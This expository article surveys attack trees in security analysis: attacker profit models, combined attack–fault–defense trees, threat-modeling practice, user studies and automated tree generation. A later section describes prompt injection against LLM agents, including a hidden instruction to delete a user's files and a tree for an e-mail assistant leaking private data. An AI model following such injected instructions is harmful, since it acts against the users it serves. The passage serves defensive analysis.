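Jürgenson and Willemson, in *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, found that the 2006 model underestimates the attacker's expected profit because it allows him only one child at each OR node. In their example, the attacker gains 10,000 if he achieves (A or B) and C. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8, costs 100 and brings a penalty of 1,000 whether or not it succeeds, for a total of 1,100. If he attempts A and C, his expected profit is 0.64 × 10,000 − 2,200 = 4,200, which is the 2006 model's result. If he attempts B as well, his chance of success rises to 0.768 and his expected profit to 7,680 − 3,300 = 4,380.

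Here the attack is profitable under both calculations, but in other cases the older one wrongly implies that the system is safe. Suppose a burglar must spend 500 on a van, has two ways into a house that each cost 100 and work half the time, and expects loot worth 1,000. If he tries only one way, he loses 100 on average. If he tries both, he gains 750 − 700 = 50. If he tries the second way only when the first fails, his average profit rises to 100. Jürgenson and Willemson's method doesn't allow for this, because their attacker commits to every step in advance.

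The 2006 model also gives different answers for equivalent trees. A or (B and C) is logically the same as (A or B) and (A or C). Jürgenson and Willemson calculate a profit of 8,000 for one form and 6,100 for the other, because A occurs twice in the longer form and the attacker has to pay for it, and succeed at it, both times. (They print 0.1 as A's probability of success, but only 0.9 produces these results.)

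Their own method avoids the discrepancy by examining every set of leaves that achieves the root and choosing the most profitable. The result depends only on which sets succeed, so redrawing the tree can't change it, although no bottom-up calculation produces it. The running time grows exponentially with the number of leaves, which makes the method impractical for trees with many more than 20 leaves. On 500 random trees, the fast 2006 model found the same attack as this method only 17.4% of the time.

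Both methods require more data to account for the attacker's choice. The analyst needs four numbers for each leaf and an estimate of what the attacker hopes to gain, and still has to assume that the leaves are independent.

### Accidents and attacks in one tree

Many disasters happen only when an accident and an attack combine, which is a good reason to put both in one diagram. *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (2017) introduced the attack–fault tree, in which some leaves are component failures and others are attack steps. Analysts can use it to estimate the likelihood, cost and impact of a disruption.

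Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025), in *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*, describe a case in which an attack can disable a safety device. The device, Gridshield, keeps electric cars from overloading the power grid. A sender monitors the grid and broadcasts commands, and receivers in the chargers reduce the charging power. It backs up an ordinary load management system, which can itself fail. A simplified tree looks like this:

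- The grid overloads (AND)
  - Load management fails (OR)
    - A sensor gives false readings (accident)
    - Someone hacks the system to manipulate the electricity market (attack)
  - Gridshield fails to reduce charging (OR)
    - Too many receivers break down (accident)
    - Someone jams the commands to too many receivers (attack)
    - Someone takes over the sender (attack)

Of the tree's six minimal sets, one contains only accidents, two contain only attacks, and three combine both, such as a faulty sensor with jammed receivers. Neither a fault tree nor an attack tree alone would contain the combined sets. The sender is like the master key, because whoever controls it doesn't have to jam the receivers one by one. Soltani and colleagues conclude that a large-scale attack is unlikely without an insider. Their tree can show that an attack needs an insider, but it has no probabilities,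 so it can't show how rare insiders are.

Adding probabilities would bring back the problem of the OR node. Suppose the receivers break down with probability 0.01, jamming works with probability 0.1, and taking over the sender works with probability 0.05. An attacker with one attempt chooses jamming, and the breakdown may happen whatever he does, so Gridshield fails with probability 1 − (0.99 × 0.9) = 0.109. Treating all three leaves as accidents gives 0.154. A combined tree therefore needs two kinds of OR node, one for choices and one for chance. Stoelinga and colleagues examined six models that combine attack trees and fault trees, including attack–fault trees, and found that none of the methods for analyzing them made this distinction.

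Under the logic that attack trees and fault trees share, an extra event can't stop the root from happening, but combining the trees can change this. Kolb and colleagues give the example of a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps the occupants in a fire. Because locking the door contributes to one disaster and prevents the other, the combined tree needs some form of NOT. The minimal sets then no longer determine which combinations of events cause the root.

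### Defenses in the combined tree

In 2021 Budde and colleagues knew of no model that combined fault trees with attack trees and also included defenses. The survey by Kolb and colleagues lists one from 2015, the failure–attack–countermeasure graph. But Soltani, Diale and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* that the 2015 work neither defined what its graphs mean nor analyzed them, so a gap remained, though a smaller one than Budde and colleagues described.

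*Safety-Security Analysis via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2024) filled this gap with a model whose leaves represent failures, attack steps and defenses. In a small example from the satellite paper, the system fails if component failure C1 and attack A1 both occur, or if at least two of A1, A2 and C2 occur. Defense D1 protects against the pair C1 and A1 unless component C3 fails. Defense D2 blocks the combinations of A1, A2 and C2.

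| Active defenses | Minimal sets that cause the failure |
|---|---|
| None | {C1, A1}, {A1, A2}, {A1, C2}, {A2, C2} |
| D1 | {C1, C3, A1}, {A1, A2}, {A1, C2}, {A2, C2} |
| D2 | {C1, A1} |
| D1 and D2 | {C1, C3, A1} |

Soltani and colleagues applied the model to a cloud service for satellite ground stations from the Argentine company Ascentio. They list 22 minimal sets. No defense in the tree can stop six of them, including an insider attack, malware and human error. They cite a set that combines a stolen username and password with human error as evidence that safety and security belong in one analysis. But they also list human error as sufficient on its own, so either the two entries refer to different errors or the larger set isn't minimal.

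The satellite and Gridshield studies both examine which sets of leaves are enough to reach the root, and the parallel with fault trees already held there. Neither establishes how to calculate probabilities when some leaves are the attacker's choices.

*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) combines attacks and failures in one calculation but leaves out defenses. Its toolchain, SAFT-GT, builds attack–fault trees for a drone that may crash into a person. It identifies the software running on the drone's control system, looks up known vulnerabilities in public databases, and attaches the resulting attack trees to a fault tree drawn by a safety expert. It then calculates the mean time to a crash, and repeats this when the system changes. Pekaric and colleagues leave out defenses because, they argue, a patched component no longer appears in the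 databases as vulnerable. That reasoning holds for patches, but not for other defenses such as guards or firewalls.

SAFT-GT reverses Schneier's comparison by treating the attacker as entropy. For each vulnerability, it takes a published estimate of the probability that someone will exploit it and converts this into a constant rate, as if an attack were a random component failure. A probability of 10% within 30 days becomes a mean time to attack of about 285 days. Pekaric and colleagues also quote a definition of the estimate that covers twelve months, and with that period the same 10% would give a mean time of about nine and a half years.

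The toolchain omits attacker profiles because experts would have to write them by hand, and its developers advise using the results only to compare configurations of the same system. That restriction is sensible, but the comparison can still mislead. If several vulnerabilities could cause the same failure, the toolchain joins them with an OR node and counts them all. An update that removed ten minor flaws but introduced one serious one could then make the drone appear safer, even though it gave a deliberate attacker the flaw he needed.

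## Building and using attack trees for software and machine learning

Schneier's 1999 article includes a short procedure for building an attack tree. The analyst lists the goals an attacker might have and starts a separate tree for each. Under each goal, the analyst writes every attack that comes to mind, does the same for each subgoal, and stops when there is nothing to add. Someone else then takes the tree and adds what the analyst missed. Schneier expects several rounds of this, possibly over several months.

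His worked example is the tree for the e-mail program PGP. Its main branches are:

- Read a message encrypted with PGP (OR)
  - Break the encryption itself
  - Capture the screen while the recipient reads the message
  - Copy the recipient's private key once he has unlocked it
  - Learn the passphrase that unlocks the key (OR)
    - Record his keystrokes
    - Guess it

PGP's users worried about whether their RSA keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long, but the choice hardly mattered. The root of the tree is an OR node, so its cost is that of the cheapest branch, and breaking the encryption was already far more expensive than other attacks, such as guessing the passphrase. Even a passphrase of eight random lowercase letters allows only about 200 billion combinations, compared with more than 10³⁸ keys for the cipher that PGP applied to the message. Schneier compares a longer key to one enormous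 stake in the ground, which helps only if the enemy runs straight into it.

His conclusion depends on which goal is at the root of the tree. Recording keystrokes gives the attacker one person's messages. An intelligence agency that wanted to read millions of stored messages would find the encryption a much more attractive target, so key length would matter in a tree with that goal.

### One part of threat modeling

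Shostack (2014), in *Threat Modeling*, gives attack trees a smaller role than Salter and colleagues did, who had presented them as a complete approach to threat modeling. His framework has four steps: describe the system, find out what can go wrong, decide what to do about it, and check the work. Trees help with the second. An analyst can use them instead of a checklist such as Microsoft's STRIDE (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege), or use them to organize threats found with the checklist.

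Shostack suggests ready-made first branches, such as physical access, software and people, or the stages of a product's life from design to disposal. He advises analysts to mark attacks that existing defenses prevent rather than delete them, so later readers know someone considered them. But he finds trees very hard to create. One team drew a large set of them for the US Election Assistance Commission. The team tried to sort the threats into a tree as a group but failed, so individual members had to do it.

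British official guidance also treats attack trees as one tool among several. The Government Security Group's *Performing threat modelling*, last updated in October 2025, recommends them for workshops on new government services, along with STRIDE and the catalogs of attack techniques maintained by the US research organization MITRE. The National Cyber Security Centre includes attack trees in its risk management toolbox, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

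*Threat Modelling*, internal guidance from the UK's Government Digital Service, describes "Attack Tree workshops" that don't require anyone to draw a tree. The team writes threats on sticky notes, rates each from 0 to 5 for the attacker's reward and for difficulty, and ranks them by reward minus difficulty. The ranking doesn't record which steps an attacker must combine. It also gives a valuable target that is hard to reach (5 − 4) the same score as a minor one that anyone can reach (1 − 0).

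ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation No. 155 emphasize structured threat modeling for vehicles, which gives car manufacturers a regulatory reason to draw attack trees. *STAF* (2025) reports that engineers often use the trees to map an attacker's possible paths, and *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) calls them the core artifact of the threat analysis. Engineers still turn finished trees into security tests mostly by hand, a task that *STAF* tries to automate.

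### Missing attacks and unclear labels

Shostack points out that someone could pour liquid nitrogen on a safe and hit it with a hammer. Schneier's tree has no leaf for this attack, and an analyst could follow the whole procedure without noticing that it is missing.

An analyst who forgets a child of an OR node has overlooked an attack, so the system may look safer than it is. Forgetting a child of an AND node leaves out a required step and its cost, which makes the attack look cheaper than it is. The omission under an OR node is the dangerous one, and the "unknown attack" leaves in Schneier's patent are meant to guard against it.

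A leaf for an unknown attack adds little to the analysis. The cheapest known attack on the safe costs $10,000. If the analyst prices the unknown attack at $5,000, the cost at the root becomes $5,000, which is just a guess. If the analyst prices it at $50,000, the root stays at $10,000 and the leaf has no effect.

Trees can also lack attacks that are public knowledge. Huawei's cloud company has not updated 77% of the 241 attack trees in its library in the last four years, according to *SynAT* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The library lacked format-string attacks, which programmers have known about since around 2000. Schneier considered reuse one of the method's main benefits, but an analyst who reuses an old tree also inherits its gaps.

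Even a complete tree is of little use if readers can't tell what its nodes mean. In *An ontological lens on attack trees*, Ítalo Oliveira and colleagues examine a published tree about an industrial control system whose nodes include "Database" and "Workstation". One of its minimal attacks leads from "Database" through "Incorrect estimates to customers" to the compromise of the system. Because the labels have no verbs, a reader can't tell what the attacker does to the database, so a cost assigned to that leaf would have no clear meaning.

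Oliveira and colleagues also object that the method gives analysts little guidance on how to divide a goal or check whether the result is correct. They expect that two people analyzing the same scenario would draw completely different trees, though they did not test this. Different shapes would be harmless if the trees had the same attack suite, as the two trees for stealing a password do, but different leaves would be a problem.

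Their remedy is to tie every tree to a formal vocabulary of risk that distinguishes attackers, assets, vulnerabilities and events. Shostack has a simpler remedy for the labels, which is to write them all in the same active form, such as "modify file". His ready-made branches also help somewhat with dividing the root, but not much with the levels below it.

### Experiments with users

In two experiments published in 2009, Andreas Opdahl and Guttorm Sindre compared attack trees with misuse cases, which describe how someone could abuse a system's functions. The experiments had 28 and 35 students, and each student used both techniques. The students found more threats with attack trees, especially when they had no ready-made diagram of the system's functions to start from.

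*Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (2014) describes a similar experiment with practitioners in their workplace. They too tended to find more threats with attack trees, while misuse cases tended to draw their attention to threats from earlier stages of development. The number of threats is a crude measure, because ten variants of password theft count for more than one serious design flaw. But finding the same result with both students and practitioners is decent evidence that trees help people think of attacks.

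In *From Attack Trees to Attack Graphs*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Gerritse (2026) tested whether people can read attack trees correctly. Thirty-six participants saw attack scenarios both as attack–defense trees and as attack graphs, in which the nodes are states of the system and the arrows are the attacker's actions. Half saw the tree first and half saw the graph first.

| Result | Tree | Graph |
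|---|---|---|
| Identified the attacker's goal (a different scenario for each diagram) | 35 of 36 | 35 of 36 |
| Rated the defenses clear or very clear | 29 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Found both valid attacks from the first diagram shown | 3 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Preferred this diagram overall | 29 of 36 | 7 of 36 |

Most participants preferred the tree, although it produced worse answers than the graph on the hardest task. The groups were small, but chance alone would produce a gap as large as 3 to 10 only about 4% of the time. The graph made the task easier because Gerritse's software lists every attack and draws each as its own path. Participants who saw the tree had to combine its AND, OR and sequential nodes in their heads. A program can do this without error using rules like Mauw and Oostdijk's, so it makes sense for people to draw the tree and software to list its attacks.

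In earlier work that Gerritse summarizes, Lallie and colleagues also found that people generally understood attack graphs better, but they compared the graphs with fault trees rather than attack trees. In a later study by the same group, analysts and security professionals preferred attack graphs to attack trees, unlike most of Gerritse's participants.

### Machine learning systems

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning provides names for the branches of a tree about a trained model. For models that classify or predict, its main classes are evasion (giving a finished model inputs that it misjudges), poisoning (corrupting the training data or the model) and privacy attacks, which include copying the model. The taxonomy lists these separately, but in a tree one can be a step toward another, as in this example of a spam filter:

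- Get spam past the filter (OR)
  - Poison the training data (AND)
    - Place misleading examples where the company collects its data
    - The company trains on them without noticing
  - Evade the finished filter (OR)
    - Try many messages on the real filter
    - Work from a copy (AND)
      - Steal or imitate the model
      - Find a message that the copy lets through
      - The real filter makes the same mistake

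The company could limit how many messages a stranger can test. This would hamper trial and error on the real filter and make the model harder to imitate.

Language model agents, which read documents and use tools on a person's behalf, are vulnerable to a newer kind of attack called prompt injection. Conventional software can keep data separate from code, so that a computer doesn't execute a document as a program. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) identifies the lack of this separation in agents as the root cause of prompt injection. The model receives its user's request and a stranger's web page together and may follow instructions hidden in the page. In one example, a user asks for a summary of the news, and the agent finds a page containing an instruction to delete all the user's files.

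The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that researchers have gradually moved from impractical attacks, which require knowledge of a model's internals, to more practical ones against agents whose internals the attacker can't see.

An attacker can also use prompt injection to make an agent leak data, as *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) explains. For an assistant that handles a person's e-mail, the tree might look like this:

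- An outsider obtains the user's private data (OR)
  - The assistant sends the data out (AND)
    - It can read private data
    - It reads text that an attacker wrote
    - It has a channel to the outside (OR)
      - It can send e-mail
      - It can open web addresses
    - It follows the attacker's instructions
  - An employee of the provider copies the data

The software developer Simon Willison called the first three conditions the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of them blocks this route, however the model behaves. An assistant with no channel to the outside may still obey the attacker, but it can't send the data out. The owner has to close every channel, because the channels are children of an OR node and the attacker needs only one. Removing the attacker's text would work equally well, but an e-mail assistant would be much less useful if it couldn't read messages from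 strangers.

Shostack recommends using only OR nodes in trees for people who aren't security experts. That would be a mistake here, because the AND node shows the owner that a single change is enough to block the attack. The change protects only against this route. The provider's employee can still copy the data, and the agent that deleted its user's files needed neither private data nor a way to send data out.

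Developers can train a model to ignore an attacker's instructions, which makes the fourth condition less likely but not impossible. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Sending 500 e-mails costs almost nothing, so the right value for the leaf depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, which a plain attack tree doesn't show. The attempts also may not be independent. If one assistant in a hundred always obeys a particular message and the rest never do, sending it 500 times to the same assistant leaves the chance at 1%.

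Researchers can at least measure such leaves by experiment. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents During Task Execution* (2025) tested agents on simulated banking tasks. Most resisted revealing passwords but could still leak other personal data they had seen during the task. Success varied with the model, the user's task and the injected request. An average over these cases would understate the risk from an attacker who can choose the most vulnerable ones.

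### Trees generated by software

For large systems, building attack trees by hand is tedious and error-prone and leaves some attacks out, according to *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (Konsta, Spiga and colleagues, 2023). The survey reviews 20 papers on automatic methods. Some methods translate a model of the system into a tree using fixed rules, some analyze the model for security failures, and some match it with known vulnerabilities. All of them need a description of the system, and few come with tools that others can use.

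Language models can help build attack trees from less orderly material. Jiang and colleagues use posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A language model selects the relevant sentences, a second model extracts the attack steps and the relations between them, and fixed rules assemble the tree. The extraction scored 81% for steps and 88% for relations on F1, a measure that penalizes both errors and omissions. If errors and omissions are equally common, about a fifth of the extracted steps are wrong and the system misses about a fifth of the real ones.

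*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) starts from an application's source code. The system, developed at Amazon Web Services, divides the work among several agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). Leo, Dykyi and colleagues tested it on seven sample applications and compared it with a single agent that did everything in one conversation. A panel of language models scored the results on a scale where 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 means good. The panel also evaluated the labels that link each step to a technique in MITRE's ATT&CK catalog.

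| Result | Several agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Labels the panel accepted | 29% | 63% |
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |

The larger system's labels were worse because a separate text-matching program assigned them, whereas the single agent chose its own. The panel rated completeness without an expert's tree for comparison, so the study doesn't establish what share of attacks each system missed or whether the larger system's extra steps helped it miss fewer.

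Leo and colleagues also define every path from the root to a leaf as a complete attack scenario, which is true only of a tree without AND nodes. Under their definition, the e-mail assistant's ability to read private data would be a complete attack by itself. Their probability calculation does distinguish AND from OR, but a step's probability depends partly on how closely its wording matches its ATT&CK label, and the panel rejected 71% of those labels.

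*GARAGE* (2026) measured errors more directly, though in attack graphs rather than attack trees. In 320 experiments based on four well-documented attacks on cars, 76.9% of the generated graphs contained at least one invented element. The rate ranged from 52.5% for GPT-5.2 to 95.0% for Qwen3-Coder. Newer models may invent less, but omissions are harder for a human reviewer to fix than inventions, because the reviewer may never notice that a step is missing.

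Schneier warned that leaf values change as attacks become easier. Attackers with access to an application's source code could also use a tool like *ThreatForest* to plan attacks, for under $8 and in about nine minutes per application. Leo and colleagues did not carry out the attacks, so their results don't show that any step has become cheaper or requires less skill. An analyst updating an old tree should start with the leaves whose cost is mostly skilled labor, because AI is most likely to have made those cheaper.
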